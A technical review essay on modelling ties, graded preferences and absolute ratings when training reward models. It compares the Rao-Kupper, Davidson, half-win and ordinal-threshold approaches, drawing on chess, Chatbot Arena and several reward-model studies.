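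In chess, one reason for the poor fit is that strong players draw more often than weak ones. Under the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models, the chance of a draw depends only on the difference in strength between the players, so two equally matched beginners should draw as often as two equally matched grandmasters. Glickman checked this on 19,453 games from international tournaments between 1995 and 2007, using only games where the players were within 200 rating points of each other. About 39% were draws, and the odds of a draw rose with the players' average rating even after accounting for the difference between them.

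Glickman then extended Davidson's model so that the tie parameter could change with the players' average strength, and fitted it to 24,888 games from the US Open between 2006 and 2019. If White has no advantage, the fitted formula gives two players rated 1500 a 24% chance of a draw. The chance rises to 28% when both are rated about 1850 and to about 34% when both are rated 2200. Letting draws depend on strength lowered the deviance information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises complexity, from 44,553 to 43,821. Analysts usually treat a drop of two or three points as meaningful.

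It is an open question whether ties between answers become more common as quality rises, as draws do in chess. Two excellent answers to a simple factual question may be nearly identical, while two bad ones can go wrong in different ways. But judges might also dismiss two bad answers as equally useless, which would make ties more common among bad answers. If ties did depend on quality, the tie rate would give some evidence of whether a pair of answers is excellent or very bad, which wins and losses alone cannot show.

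### Different ties for different chatbots

*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test of these models on judgments about language models. It covers 1,374,996 votes from Chatbot Arena on 129 chatbots in 3,455 different pairings. Ties made up 20.4% of the votes.

With a single ν for all pairings, Rao-Kupper and Davidson performed almost identically, with average log-losses of 1.0095 and 1.0100. Both models were poor at predicting which pairs of chatbots tied often, so Ameli and colleagues let ν vary from pair to pair.

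The team gave each chatbot a short list of numbers and calculated ν for each pairing from the two chatbots' lists, because a separate ν for every pairing would have added thousands of parameters and many pairings had few votes. If a chatbot ties often regardless of opponent, its list can raise ν in all its pairings. The table shows the results for the Rao-Kupper model. The tie error is the typical gap between the predicted and actual number of ties in a pairing, weighted towards pairings with more votes. For the last column, the team fitted each model to 90% of the data and tested it on the remaining 10%.

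| Tie parameters | Total parameters | Log-loss | Tie error, all data | Tie error, held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ν for all pairings | 130 | 1.0095 | 103.5 | 67.4 |
| 10 numbers per chatbot | 1,419 | 1.0055 | 23.1 | 32.1 |
| 20 numbers per chatbot | 2,709 | 1.0050 | 16.8 | 66.4 |

The tie error on held-out data fell by about half with 10 numbers per chatbot, but nearly all of that gain disappeared with 20, even though the fit to the full dataset kept improving. This is a clear sign of overfitting. Davidson's model showed the same pattern: its held-out tie error was 70.0 with a single ν, 31.4 with 10 numbers and 73.4 with 20.

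Ameli and colleagues describe the improvement as two orders of magnitude. That matches their results for each chatbot's overall tie rate, but a model with many parameters per chatbot can easily reproduce that rate. For individual pairings, the error fell about sixfold at best on the data used for fitting, and about twofold on held-out data.

The gain is smaller on other measures. Log-loss improved by less than half a percent, because even with the exact tie rate for a pairing, a model cannot predict which votes will be ties. On held-out data, with every pairing counted equally, using 10 numbers per chatbot did not change the divergence between predicted and actual results for the Rao-Kupper model and reduced it by about 10% for Davidson's. The benefit probably lies mostly in the pairings with the most votes.

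Ameli and colleagues ranked chatbots with 30 models, including Bradley-Terry models that dropped ties and others that counted them as half-wins. Any two models put at least about 98% of chatbot pairs in the same order, and the top places were especially stable. Someone who only wants to know which chatbot is best therefore gains little from modelling ties.

Modelling ties can help a reward model more than a chatbot leaderboard, because training a policy depends on the size of the gaps between rewards as well as their order. But a reward model has much less data on each item. A chatbot in an arena receives thousands of votes, while an answer in a training set may appear in only one comparison, which is too little data to estimate its own tie parameter, ν. A developer who wanted ν to vary would have to make it depend on something that recurs across comparisons, such as the judge or the type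 of prompt.

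## The case for graded preferences and half-win labels

Some researchers treat a tie as the middle of a scale of preference strength, with "slightly better" on either side and "much better" further out. Half-win labels form the shortest scale of this kind, with only a loss, a tie and a win. Longer scales also record how strong a preference is, but a developer then has to decide what the words on the scale mean.

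### Half a point for a draw

Arpad Elo devised his chess rating system in the late 1950s. After each game, a player's rating changes by

K × (score − expected score).

The Elo system scores a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. After a game, a player's rating changes by a constant, K, times the difference between the actual score and the expected score, which is a logistic function of the rating gap. On the international chess federation's scale, a player rated 200 points below an opponent has an expected score of 0.24, so a draw raises that player's rating by 0.26 × K.

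Reward models learn from half-win labels in the same way. If z is the label for the first answer, the training loss is the cross-entropy

loss = −z log σ(Δ) − (1 − z) log σ(−Δ),

and the push on Δ is z − σ(Δ).

Elo's method uses draws but has no formula for how likely a draw is. Szczecinski and Djebbi (2019), in *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm*, worked backwards to find one that fits the method:

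1. Without draws, the chances of a win and a loss add up to one: σ(v) + σ(−v) = 1, where v is the rating gap.
2. Squaring both sides gives σ(v)² + σ(−v)² + 2σ(v)σ(−v) = 1.
3. The three terms can serve as the probabilities of a win, a loss and a draw.

Fitting this three-outcome model one game at a time produces Elo's updates, apart from a factor of two that K absorbs. When v is 0, the chance of a draw is one half. The model is Davidson's with ν = 1, on a scale where every gap is half as large. Using half-win labels therefore amounts to choosing a tie-aware likelihood in which equal answers tie half the time, regardless of the data. Szczecinski and Djebbi's κ-Elo adds a parameter for the frequency of draws.

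Half-win labels sensibly treat a long run of draws as evidence that two competitors are close. Suppose A beats B six times, loses twice and draws 92 games. Half-win labels give A a score of 52% and a Δ of 0.08. Davidson's model, fitted to these games alone with ν estimated from them, puts the odds of a win to a loss at 3 to 1, which makes Δ 1.10, the same as it would be without the draws. The statistician H. A. David questioned this feature of the model, and *Tied Pools and Drawn Games* also argues that draws between two players are relevant to the gap between them. The two methods differ more in the size of the gaps than in the order of the competitors, since both rank competitors by score when all of them meet equally often.

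Christiano and colleagues gave half-win labels to clips that a person called equally good, but not to clips that the person could not compare. A label of 0.5 trains the model to give two clips similar rewards, and a person who cannot compare them has given no reason to think that their values are close. The team also trained on labels from simulated judges, who declared a tie whenever two clips earned the same number of points. This happened fairly often in Atari games with rare rewards, because both clips frequently earned nothing. Christiano and colleagues say that such ties still provide "significant information" as long as they are not too common, but they did not test this separately.

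### Labels between a half and one

Liu, Pan and colleagues extended the half-win label to longer scales in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*. A five-point scale might use the labels 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, with 0.75 for "slightly better". The loss is the same cross-entropy as before, so the method needs no tie parameter.

The theory depends on one assumption, that the average label for any pair equals the share of the population that prefers the first answer. Liu, Pan and colleagues call this the wisdom of the crowd, a reference to a competition that Francis Galton described in 1907, in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. Their average guess was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198.

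If 80% of people prefer the first answer, many patterns of labelling satisfy the assumption. The table gives the least noisy pattern for each scale.

| Labels available | Labels the judges give | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 1 (80%), 0 (20%) | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 1 (60%), 0.5 (40%) | 0.8 | 0.06 |
| 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 1 (20%), 0.75 (80%) | 0.8 | 0.01 |
| Any number | 0.8 (100%) | 0.8 | 0 |

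The expected loss is the same in every row because the cross-entropy is linear in the label, so only the average label matters. With unlimited data, training on any of the four scales would therefore produce the same reward. With limited data, the finer scales estimate the average more precisely because their labels vary less. In this example, about 27 win-or-loss labels give as precise an estimate as 10 labels that include ties.

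Liu, Pan and colleagues prove a general version of this result using Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a family of models can fit random noise. Flipping a weighted coin turns a judge's graded label into a win-or-loss label, so that 0.75 becomes a win three times in four. Win-or-loss data is therefore equivalent to graded data with added randomness, which cannot reduce the complexity. Lower complexity gives a tighter bound on how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. The result also covers DPO.

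However, the gain depends on how judges behave. Judges who pick the first answer 70% of the time, tie 20% of the time and pick the second answer 10% of the time also have an average label of 0.8, but the variance of their labels is 0.11, which is much closer to that of forced choice. The proof shows only that, under the assumption, a graded scale is no noisier than forced choice.

Counting a tie as half a win for each side assumes that judges who declare a tie would split evenly if they had to choose. In the dot-counting experiment by Jenadeleh and colleagues, workers who were unsure seem to have guessed right more than half the time, but this changed overall accuracy only slightly, partly because they were unsure about few judgments. With far more ties, a similar departure from an even split would produce a larger error.

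### Two experiments with simulated judges

Liu, Pan and colleagues tested the theory on a public dataset of about 77,000 pairs. The dataset records only winners, so they used a large reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, as the judge. They converted its score gaps into preference probabilities, scaled them so that many pairs showed only a weak preference, and drew labels from the probabilities. They then trained two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, five times on each kind of label. The experiment's five-point scale used 0.2 and 0.8 as its intermediate labels.

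The table shows average accuracy on pairs held out from the same dataset and on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs from other sources.

| Labels | Llama, held-out | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, held-out | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win or loss | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |
| With ties | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
| Five-point scale | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
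| Exact probability | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

Finer labels hardly changed accuracy on held-out pairs but improved results on RewardBench. Adding ties alone gave about two thirds of the total gain there for Llama and three quarters for Gemma. If this pattern holds for human judges, the half-win label offers most of the benefit of a graded scale. Swapping the two answers turns a label z into 1 − z and should leave a tie unchanged, so a tie must be labelled 0.5. No similar rule determines the value of "slightly better", so a graded scale also requires choosing one.

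But the experiment cannot show whether human labels meet the wisdom-of-the-crowd assumption, because the team generated labels that satisfy it. The simulated judges were also unusually reliable. When they could declare ties, they followed the least noisy pattern in the earlier table and never picked the answer with the lower score. Human judges do make that mistake, so adding ties would probably help less with their labels.

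The other experiment varied the share of ties while keeping the training set at 32,768 pairs. The log-loss in the table compares the trained model's predictions with the simulated judge's probabilities, and lower is better.

| Share of ties | Llama, held-out | Llama, RewardBench | Llama, log-loss | Gemma, held-out | Gemma, RewardBench | Gemma, log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.2% | 76.6% | 1.04 | 93.6% | 83.2% | 6.48 |
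| 25% | 93.4% | 76.7% | 0.33 | 94.7% | 84.9% | 0.60 |
| 50% | 93.4% | 75.5% | 0.42 | 95.3% | 82.8% | 0.58 |
| 75% | 92.7% | 77.5% | 0.53 | 95.2% | 82.4% | 0.61 |
| 100% | 34.3% | 44.2% | 0.69 | 48.1% | 49.3% | 0.69 |

Training only on ties fails, because a model can fit them perfectly by giving every answer the same reward. When ties make up between 0% and 75% of the training data, their effect on RewardBench accuracy is small and has no clear direction. That is still a fairly good result for ties, because each one replaced a decisive pair, whereas a developer who drops ties usually has no decisive pairs to replace them with.

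The log-loss changes far more, and much of this is due to how the simulation is designed. Once the ties are discarded, every remaining label matches the simulated judge's preference. Nothing in the training data then keeps the gaps between rewards small, so the reward model becomes extremely overconfident. Human judges disagree with one another on close pairs, which would limit the overconfidence even if ties were discarded.

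### Thresholds on a longer scale

Liu, Pan and colleagues object to the Rao-Kupper model because it has a tie parameter to tune and would need more parameters for a longer scale. They add that a reward model doesn't need to predict ties, only which answers people prefer. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) estimate the extra parameters along with the rewards instead of tuning them.

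They use the cumulative logit, a standard statistical model for ordered categories. It extends the Rao-Kupper idea of a threshold, with a series of thresholds that divides the judge's noisy impression of Δ into grades. A seven-point scale needs six thresholds, and a tie is the interval between the two innermost ones. The probability that the judge's grade falls below a threshold ζ is

P(grade below ζ) = σ(ζ − Δ),

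and the probability of any one grade is the difference between the values at its upper and lower thresholds.

With thresholds at ±0.4, ±1.2 and ±2.5, the model gives a pair with a Δ of 0.8 a 17% chance of a tie, 20% for "slightly better", 25% for "better" and 15% for "much better". The remaining 23% covers the three grades that favour the second answer.

With three grades and thresholds at −ζ and ζ, the cumulative logit is the Rao-Kupper model. Davidson's model is the three-grade case of a different family, the adjacent-category logit, in which the log-odds of each grade against the one below it increase linearly with Δ. Under Davidson's model, the odds of a win against a tie are e^(Δ/2)/(2ν) and the odds of a tie against a loss are 2νe^(Δ/2), so both log-odds increase linearly with Δ.

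The cumulative model still holds, with the same Δ, when a developer merges neighbouring grades, which helps when datasets use scales of different lengths. If the developer deletes a grade instead, the adjacent-category model keeps the odds between any two remaining grades. This is why decisive pairs still follow Bradley-Terry under Davidson's model after ties are dropped.

When thresholds are learned, they and the rewards can grow without limit. If a reward model already puts every training pair in the right interval, scaling up all rewards and thresholds by the same factor makes the data more probable. Afsharrad and colleagues prove this and add a penalty on large thresholds to prevent the growth. They also prove that the thresholds must be symmetric around zero if judges apply the same standard whichever answer comes first.

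### Margins and other shortcuts

Developers have mostly used preference strength in simpler ways, if at all. The most common practice, according to Lambert, is to reduce graded labels to a winner and a loser. Meta tried to keep more of the information in *Llama 2* (2023). Its annotators had to choose an answer and then say whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better/unsure". The reward model's loss included a margin m that depended on the grade:

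loss = −log σ(Δ − m),

where Δ is the winner's reward minus the loser's. Meta tested one version with margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0, from the strongest grade to the weakest, and another with margins a third as large.

Small and large margins both raised accuracy slightly on Meta's test set for helpfulness, from 62.5% without a margin to 63.0% and 62.9% respectively. Large margins raised accuracy from 79.1% to 80.7% on pairs with a significantly better answer, but lowered it from 54.5% to 54.3% on pairs with the weakest grade of preference. The margins also pushed the rewards towards two extremes, and Meta warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such a change. Lambert reports that Meta later removed the margin for Llama 3 because the improvements diminished with scale.

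The margin loss does not really treat a tie as the middle of a scale. The next table shows how each label would move a gap of 0.8 under three methods. The soft labels are 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65, an example set from Afsharrad and colleagues. The learned thresholds come from the worked example. A plus sign means the gap widens.

| Judgment | Soft label | Large margin | Learned thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
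| Much or significantly better | +0.26 | +0.90 | +0.85 |
| Better | +0.16 | +0.77 | +0.44 |
| Slightly better | +0.06 | +0.55 | 0.00 |
| Negligibly better, or a tie | −0.04 | +0.31 | −0.37 |

With a margin, even an unsure judge's label widens the gap by 0.31, the same as under ordinary Bradley-Terry. The other two methods can leave the gap unchanged or narrow it. The margin method's inability to do this probably mattered more as Meta's models improved, because the share of pairs in the weakest grade rose sharply over 14 batches of data.

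Afsharrad and colleagues compared these methods on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two datasets in which people graded preferences on a seven-point scale. They also included a scaled loss, which makes a strong preference count up to three times as much as a weak one. They trained three language models on each dataset, and the table averages the published scores over the six combinations. RM-Bench also tests whether a reward model scores the right answer higher.

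| Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | 73.8% | 59.9% |
| Margin | 75.4% | 62.8% |
| Scaled loss | 76.8% | 62.0% |
| Learned thresholds, symmetric | 78.5% | 63.8% |

Learned thresholds have the best average, but a different method won five of the twelve comparisons. The team trained each model with a single random seed, so some of these differences may be chance. Without the symmetry constraint, the thresholds did no better than the margin loss. The main comparison also leaves out ordinary Bradley-Terry, so we can't tell from it how much the grades themselves added. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) tested several losses on a 27-billion-parameter model, and ordinary Bradley-Terry had the best average, 93.8. But the alternatives there were other ways of widening the gap between winner and loser, not of matching that gap to the judge's stated strength of preference.

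The soft-label approach of Liu, Pan and colleagues worked well when the labels matched the judge's probabilities by construction, but it came last among the methods compared when it used human grades and hand-picked numbers. That result is a reason for caution about the approach.

Afsharrad and colleagues compared learned thresholds with ordinary Bradley-Terry on one dataset and model. Learned thresholds reduced the number of errors on RewardBench from 433 to 282. The researchers also report that the average size of an error, measured as the reward gap in the wrong direction, fell by 87%, from 3.83 to 0.50. The 87% drop is less impressive than it looks because the penalty on the thresholds keeps all rewards small, whereas ordinary Bradley-Terry has no such limit. Dividing every Bradley-Terry reward by eight would shrink the average error about as much without changing any rankings.

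### What "slightly better" means

Judges may use the words of a graded scale differently, so one may call an answer "much better" when another would call it "slightly better". If a developer assigns pairs to judges at random, these differences mainly add noise. But if the judges most reluctant to say "much better" label all the programming questions, the reward model can learn that good and bad programs are closer in value than good and bad poems. Policy training would then do less to improve the programs.

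Liu, Pan and colleagues propose giving graded labels a numerical meaning. Their guideline tells annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the answer. This makes the label match the theory, but it asks annotators to estimate public opinion, and the team did not test it on people.

The guideline also changes what the label measures. If two answers are identical except for a typo in one, nearly everyone would choose the clean answer but call it only slightly better. Under the guideline, the label should still be close to 1. Bradley-Terry has the same problem, since it treats a preference that everyone shares as a large gap in reward. A policy trained to raise its average reward could then give up something valuable to avoid typos. This is one of the better reasons to ask how strong a preference is, but it supports using labels such as "slightly better" in their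 ordinary sense rather than the guideline's.

Afsharrad and colleagues tested their method on labels moved one grade up or down with equal probability, which they describe as a model of annotators who apply the wrong thresholds. Even when they moved every label, the RewardBench average was 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. But random shifts in both directions largely cancel out. The test did not include judges who exaggerate, which moves every label away from the middle, whichever answer wins.

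*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks each annotator's comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest, so words like "clear" and "slight" only have to be consistent within one person's work. It places a reference point with a reward gap of zero at the bottom of the ranking, then trains the model to make the ranking as probable as possible. If an annotator called one preference clear and another slight, training pushes the model towards a larger gap for the clear one and a positive gap for both. With a single comparison in the ranking, the loss is the same as in Bradley-Terry.

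Kaufmann and colleagues tested this on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers marked preferences as slight or clear. Across 30 training runs, accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, was 0.6 percentage points higher with stated strength than with Bradley-Terry, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.414). They suggest this is because self-reported strength is noisy and because the method can use only some of the data, since each ranking needs both slight and clear preferences from the same annotator. The method also discards ties, although the team notes that they could serve as evidence of small gaps.

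A measure of strength that does not depend on words worked better. MultiPref has four judgments for each pair, and ranking pairs by how much the annotators agreed raised accuracy by 3.0 points. The method then matched Bradley-Terry's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. Agreement between judges is close to what Liu, Pan and colleagues want a label to measure, and it doesn't require guessing public opinion. But it takes several judgments per pair, and it cannot tell when a unanimous preference is slight. If all four annotators rejected the answer with the typo, that pair would rank among the strongest preferences in the dataset.

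## The case for absolute ratings

Unlike graded preferences, which record how far apart two answers are, absolute ratings record whether both are good or both are bad. On a scale from 1 to 5, two answers that both score 5 are tied, as are two that both score 1, but the recorded scores distinguish the two cases. Because equal scores already indicate a tie, judges don't need a tie button and developers don't need a tie parameter.

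Few developers train on ratings directly. Lambert describes training on comparisons as common practice, with ratings often serving as extra information. Some developers convert ratings into comparisons. With UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-generated ratings, they pair the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. This discards ties and how high each answer was rated.

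### Fitting a reward model to ratings

The simplest method is regression. The network outputs one number for each answer, r, and training minimises the squared error (r − y)², where y is the rating. For two answers to the same prompt, the total error splits into two parts:

(r₁ − y₁)² + (r₂ − y₂)² = ½[Δ − (y₁ − y₂)]² + ½[(r₁ + r₂) − (y₁ + y₂)]².

The first part moves Δ towards the difference between the ratings, much as a graded preference would. If the ratings are equal, this part becomes ½Δ² and pulls Δ towards zero. The second part sets the level of the rewards, which comparisons cannot do. In the earlier example, the two answers have rewards of 1.4 and 0.6. Training pulls both rewards towards 1 if both answers are rated 1, and towards 4 if both are rated 4, but the push on Δ is the same in either case.

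Regression assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. A developer can avoid this by treating the ratings as ordered categories, with thresholds like those for graded preferences but applied to the reward of a single answer:

P(rating of k or lower) = σ(ζₖ − r).

Each category then covers a range of rewards, so equal ratings are weaker evidence of a tie than under regression. The top category has no upper limit, so two answers in it can differ a lot.

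The ideal policy depends only on the gaps in quality between answers to the same prompt, so knowing their absolute quality does not change it. Absolute quality is useful for other jobs, such as removing training examples that fall below a fixed standard. It may also help a reward model learn what good answers have in common.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, raise a different objection to comparisons, one that does affect the policy. Suppose one model corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100 units, and another gives slightly better answers to two other prompts, each improvement worth 0.2. Comparisons favour the second model by two prompts to one. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that learns only which answers won can always find the best available model. They also tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run and found that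 the loss on 27% of the prompts was higher than at the start, so training does sacrifice some prompts for others.

But Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is still a kind of comparison. Labellers stated how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, for more than 25,000 pairs, and training fitted Δ to that amount by squared error. This loss is the first part of the rating loss without the second, and a payment of zero is a tie. Whitfill and Slocum reject ordinary five-point scales because a 5 does not mean five times as good as a 1. Their argument therefore supports recording the size of the gap between answers, and ratings are only one way to do that.

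The labellers reported that stating an amount took 6 to 10% longer than picking a winner. Rewards fitted to the payments predicted held-out payments with 56% less squared error than rewards fitted to winners alone. That test favours a model trained on payments, but the result suggests the amounts were more than noise.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

The closest matched test of ratings against preferences comes from Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Annotators rated two answers to each prompt on five-point scales for helpfulness and four other qualities, then chose the better answer and graded the strength of their preference. Three to five annotators judged most pairs. The team left out a tie option to discourage "sitting-on-the-fence", and told annotators to prefer the shorter answer if the two were otherwise equal. It then dropped the 10%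 of pairs with the widest disagreement and the 22% whose average preference rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs.

The team trained the same 70-billion-parameter model in several ways. The Chat-Hard part of RewardBench pits good answers against great ones.

| Training method | RewardBench | Chat-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | 84.2 |
| Regression on all five ratings | 92.4 | 85.5 |
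| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 80.3 |
| Scaled loss, which gives strong preferences more weight | 92.7 | 83.5 |
| Scaled loss, starting from the helpfulness regression model | 93.7 | 85.7 |

Regression beat ordinary Bradley-Terry by 1.5 points on RewardBench, but most of that lead disappeared once the comparison loss used the strength of preference. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the data matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in it. The smaller differences deserve little weight, because the team also used RewardBench to choose which version of each model to report. The training data were probably not exactly matched either. HelpSteer2 has ratings for about 10,000 prompts, so the regression models could learn from near-ties that the filter had removed from the comparisons.

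The best result came from using both kinds of data. When the team replaced the annotators' comparisons in the second stage with pairs derived from the ratings, the score was 92.9, no better than regression alone. The comparisons evidently contained information that the ratings did not.

Ratings did make scores easier to interpret. The regression model's scores mostly stayed within the ratings' 0 to 4 range, so a developer could read a 4 as "perfectly helpful". Rewards from the best comparison model ranged from −33.5 to 2.7, and an answer scoring −15 was as likely to be the preferred one in its pair as the rejected one.

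In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected separate ratings and comparisons of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Thirteen crowdworkers rated 1,000 answers individually on a scale from 1 to 7, and another thirteen compared the same answers in 500 pairs, with "equal" as an option. The two methods disagreed on 59% of the pairs.

That figure depends heavily on ties. Bansal and colleagues treated equal ratings as a tie, and counted a disagreement whenever one method produced a tie and the other a winner. This happened in 45% of pairs, while the two methods produced opposite winners in only 14%. Even so, when both produced a winner, they agreed only 66% of the time.

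The breakdown also shows how well equal ratings predict a tie in a direct comparison. The next table gives the share of pairs with no overall preference in the comparison, calculated from both studies' published figures. GPT-3.5 also labelled the data, and Bansal and colleagues recorded a tie whenever its choice changed with the order of the answers.

| Judges | Ratings equal | Ratings different |
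|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, people | 54.5% | 10.1% |
| Bansal and colleagues, people | 32.6% | 29.6% |
| Bansal and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | 48.3% | 45.5% |

In the data from Bansal and colleagues, equal ratings barely made a tie more likely. One explanation is that Wang's annotators saw both answers while rating, so their ratings were already partly comparisons. Bansal and colleagues found some support for this when they had people rate two answers side by side, since those ratings disagreed with the separate ratings on 58% of pairs. But noise could also explain much of the result, because their crowdworkers often disagreed with one another.

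Equal ratings may be better evidence of a tie than Wang's figures suggest. Annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, which Wang's team takes as a sign that comparisons pick up finer differences. But annotators were told to prefer the shorter of two equal answers, and following that instruction would also have produced consistent preferences between answers they valued equally.

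Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca answers. Nearly half of GPT-3.5's comparisons were ties, which had to be discarded. When people compared the chosen answers with those of an older OpenAI model, Alpaca alone won 33.9% of the time. The rating model raised this to 39.2% and the comparison model to 45.1%. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were almost equal, at 5 points for the rating model and 4.3 for the comparison model. Each reward model did better under its own kind of judging, but the comparison model's lead was much larger.

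### Objections to rating scales

A strict rater might give a 3 to an answer that a lenient rater would give a 4. If each of them rates one of two equally good answers, the ratings will wrongly show one as better. In a comparison, one person judges both answers, so strictness cancels out. Having the same person rate both answers has much the same effect, because a constant shift in that person's ratings doesn't change the difference between them.

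Some raters also spread their scores more widely than others. Whitfill and Slocum correct for this by dividing each rater's values by their standard deviation. With ordered categories, a developer can instead fit each rater's own thresholds, as with tie buttons. Both corrections need many ratings per person. Adjusting for raters' averages also requires assigning answers at random, because otherwise a rater who was given the worst answers will look strict.

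A rater's standard can drift over time, for example if better models lead people to expect more. Comparing responses in one sitting avoids most of this problem. A developer who uses ratings can detect this drift by including the same reference answers at intervals and checking whether their scores change, but this uses part of the labelling budget.

Bunching at the top of the scale is harder to fix. About 80% of the Alpaca answers scored above 4 out of 7, and many scored 7. Wang and colleagues report an average coherence score of 3.64 out of 4. They also cite a survey study by McCarty and Shrum (2000), in which forced-choice rankings separated people's preferences more clearly than rating scales did.

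In the ordered-category model, ties become more common when ratings bunch at the top of the scale. On a five-point scale with thresholds at −3, −1, 1 and 3, independent raters give two answers with true rewards of 0 and 1 the same score 29% of the time. For rewards of 4 and 5, which are equally far apart, this rises to 67% because most ratings are at the maximum. Rating data could therefore show more ties as answers improve, even if the differences between answers are just as large, much as draws in chess are more common among strong players.

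A coarse scale hides differences elsewhere too. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tested five AI judges on 403 pairs of answers, where one answer in each pair used information about the user appropriately. When the judges scored answers separately from 1 to 5, they gave the better answer the higher score in 63.0% of pairs, tied 35.9%, and got only about 1% the wrong way round. When they compared the two answers directly, they were right 89.0% of the time. Counting half the ties as correct would bring the accuracy of the ratings to 81%, so the judges could tell many of the tied answers apart when they compared them directly.

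*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) also favours comparisons for AI judges. Its lowest reliability estimate for comparisons, 0.82, was above its highest for separate scores, 0.80. But the judges favoured the answer shown first by 8.6 percentage points, so reliable verdicts could still be biased.

Defenders of ratings can reply that judges find differences too easily when they compare answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two AI judges scored two sets of answers, and the average scores differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 on a ten-point scale. When the judges had to choose, they still picked winners, but their choices often changed when they were asked again. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) likewise reports that comparisons amplify unimportant differences in tone or style, though it accepts that separate scores can miss subtle differences. Allowing ties would address part of this complaint while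 keeping comparisons.

### "Both bad" votes and a zero point

A comparison can also record whether the answers are any good. Chatbot Arena offers two kinds of tie, "Tie" and "Tie (both bad)". *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that predicts a score for each of 130 chatbots from the prompt alone. The system uses the "Tie (both bad)" votes to give these scores a zero point.

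They call their model the grounded Rao-Kupper model. It adds an imaginary bad chatbot with a score of zero to the standard Rao-Kupper model. Let a and b be e raised to the scores of the two real chatbots, and let ν be the tie parameter, which can vary with the prompt and is at least 1. Then

P(A wins) = a / (a + νb + 1)

P(B wins) = b / (b + νa + 1)

P(both bad) = 1 / (1 + a + b),

and an ordinary tie takes up the remaining probability. If both scores are very high, the 1 in each denominator hardly matters, and the model behaves like standard Rao-Kupper.

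The table shows the predictions for evenly matched chatbots when ν is 3. Standard Rao-Kupper would give the same prediction in every row, because Δ is always zero.

| Score of both chatbots | A wins | B wins | Ordinary tie | Both bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 4.2% | 4.2% | 0.8% | 90.9% |
| 0 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 26.7% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 24.7% | 24.7% | 48.2% | 2.4% |

Frick and colleagues trained the system on up to 1.5 million votes and used it to send each Arena prompt to whichever of 34 chatbots had the highest predicted score. Their best version reached an Arena score of 1389, compared with 1364 for the strongest single chatbot in the pool. This result shows the value of scores that depend on the prompt, but it does not isolate the effect of the "both bad" votes.

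The zero point provides information a ranking would miss. By their estimate, GPT-4o-mini and the more expensive o1 were about equally likely to meet voters' minimum standard on suspenseful horror stories, but not on arithmetic.

A reward model could use the same formula, with the rewards of two answers in place of the chatbots' scores. Judges would need only one extra button. They might still disagree about what counts as bad, but they would have one standard to agree on instead of four or six. Wang and colleagues already gave their annotators a similar option, "Neither response is valid", but excluded those votes.

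### Quality levels from comparisons

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a way to learn quality levels from ordinary comparisons. The reward model reads one answer and assigns a probability to each grade from 1 to 9, using the language model's own probabilities for those digits. The chance that the first answer wins is the chance that its grade is higher:

P(first wins) = Σ P(first answer's grade is s) × P(second answer's grade is below s),

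where the sum runs over the nine grades. Training makes this probability as high as possible for the recorded winners.

Suppose the model gives each of two answers an even chance of a 6 or a 7. The first has the higher grade 25% of the time, the second 25%, and they are equal 50% of the time. The model therefore assigns a probability to ties, but it is not trained to predict them, because every training pair has a winner. The loss counts equal grades as errors and pushes the winner's grades towards 9 and the loser's towards 1. A developer with recorded ties could train the model to make equal grades more likely, although this would not determine which grade the two answers should share.

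To tie the grades to absolute quality, the team added labels of "good", "normal" and "bad", which steer answers towards grades 7 to 9, 4 to 6 and 1 to 3. It trained models of several sizes on about 130,000 pairs. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the labels hardly affected average accuracy on four benchmarks, which was 74.2% without them and 73.9% with them. But they reduced the expected calibration error, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, from 10.6% to 5.2%.

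The team suspects that its general-purpose labels, which an AI produced and people lightly corrected, were too noisy to improve accuracy consistently. More careful human labels for role-playing conversations raised the average score on a role-play test from 64.3 to 65.4. When the training data also included unlabelled general comparisons, these labels raised the score from 68.1 to 70.2.

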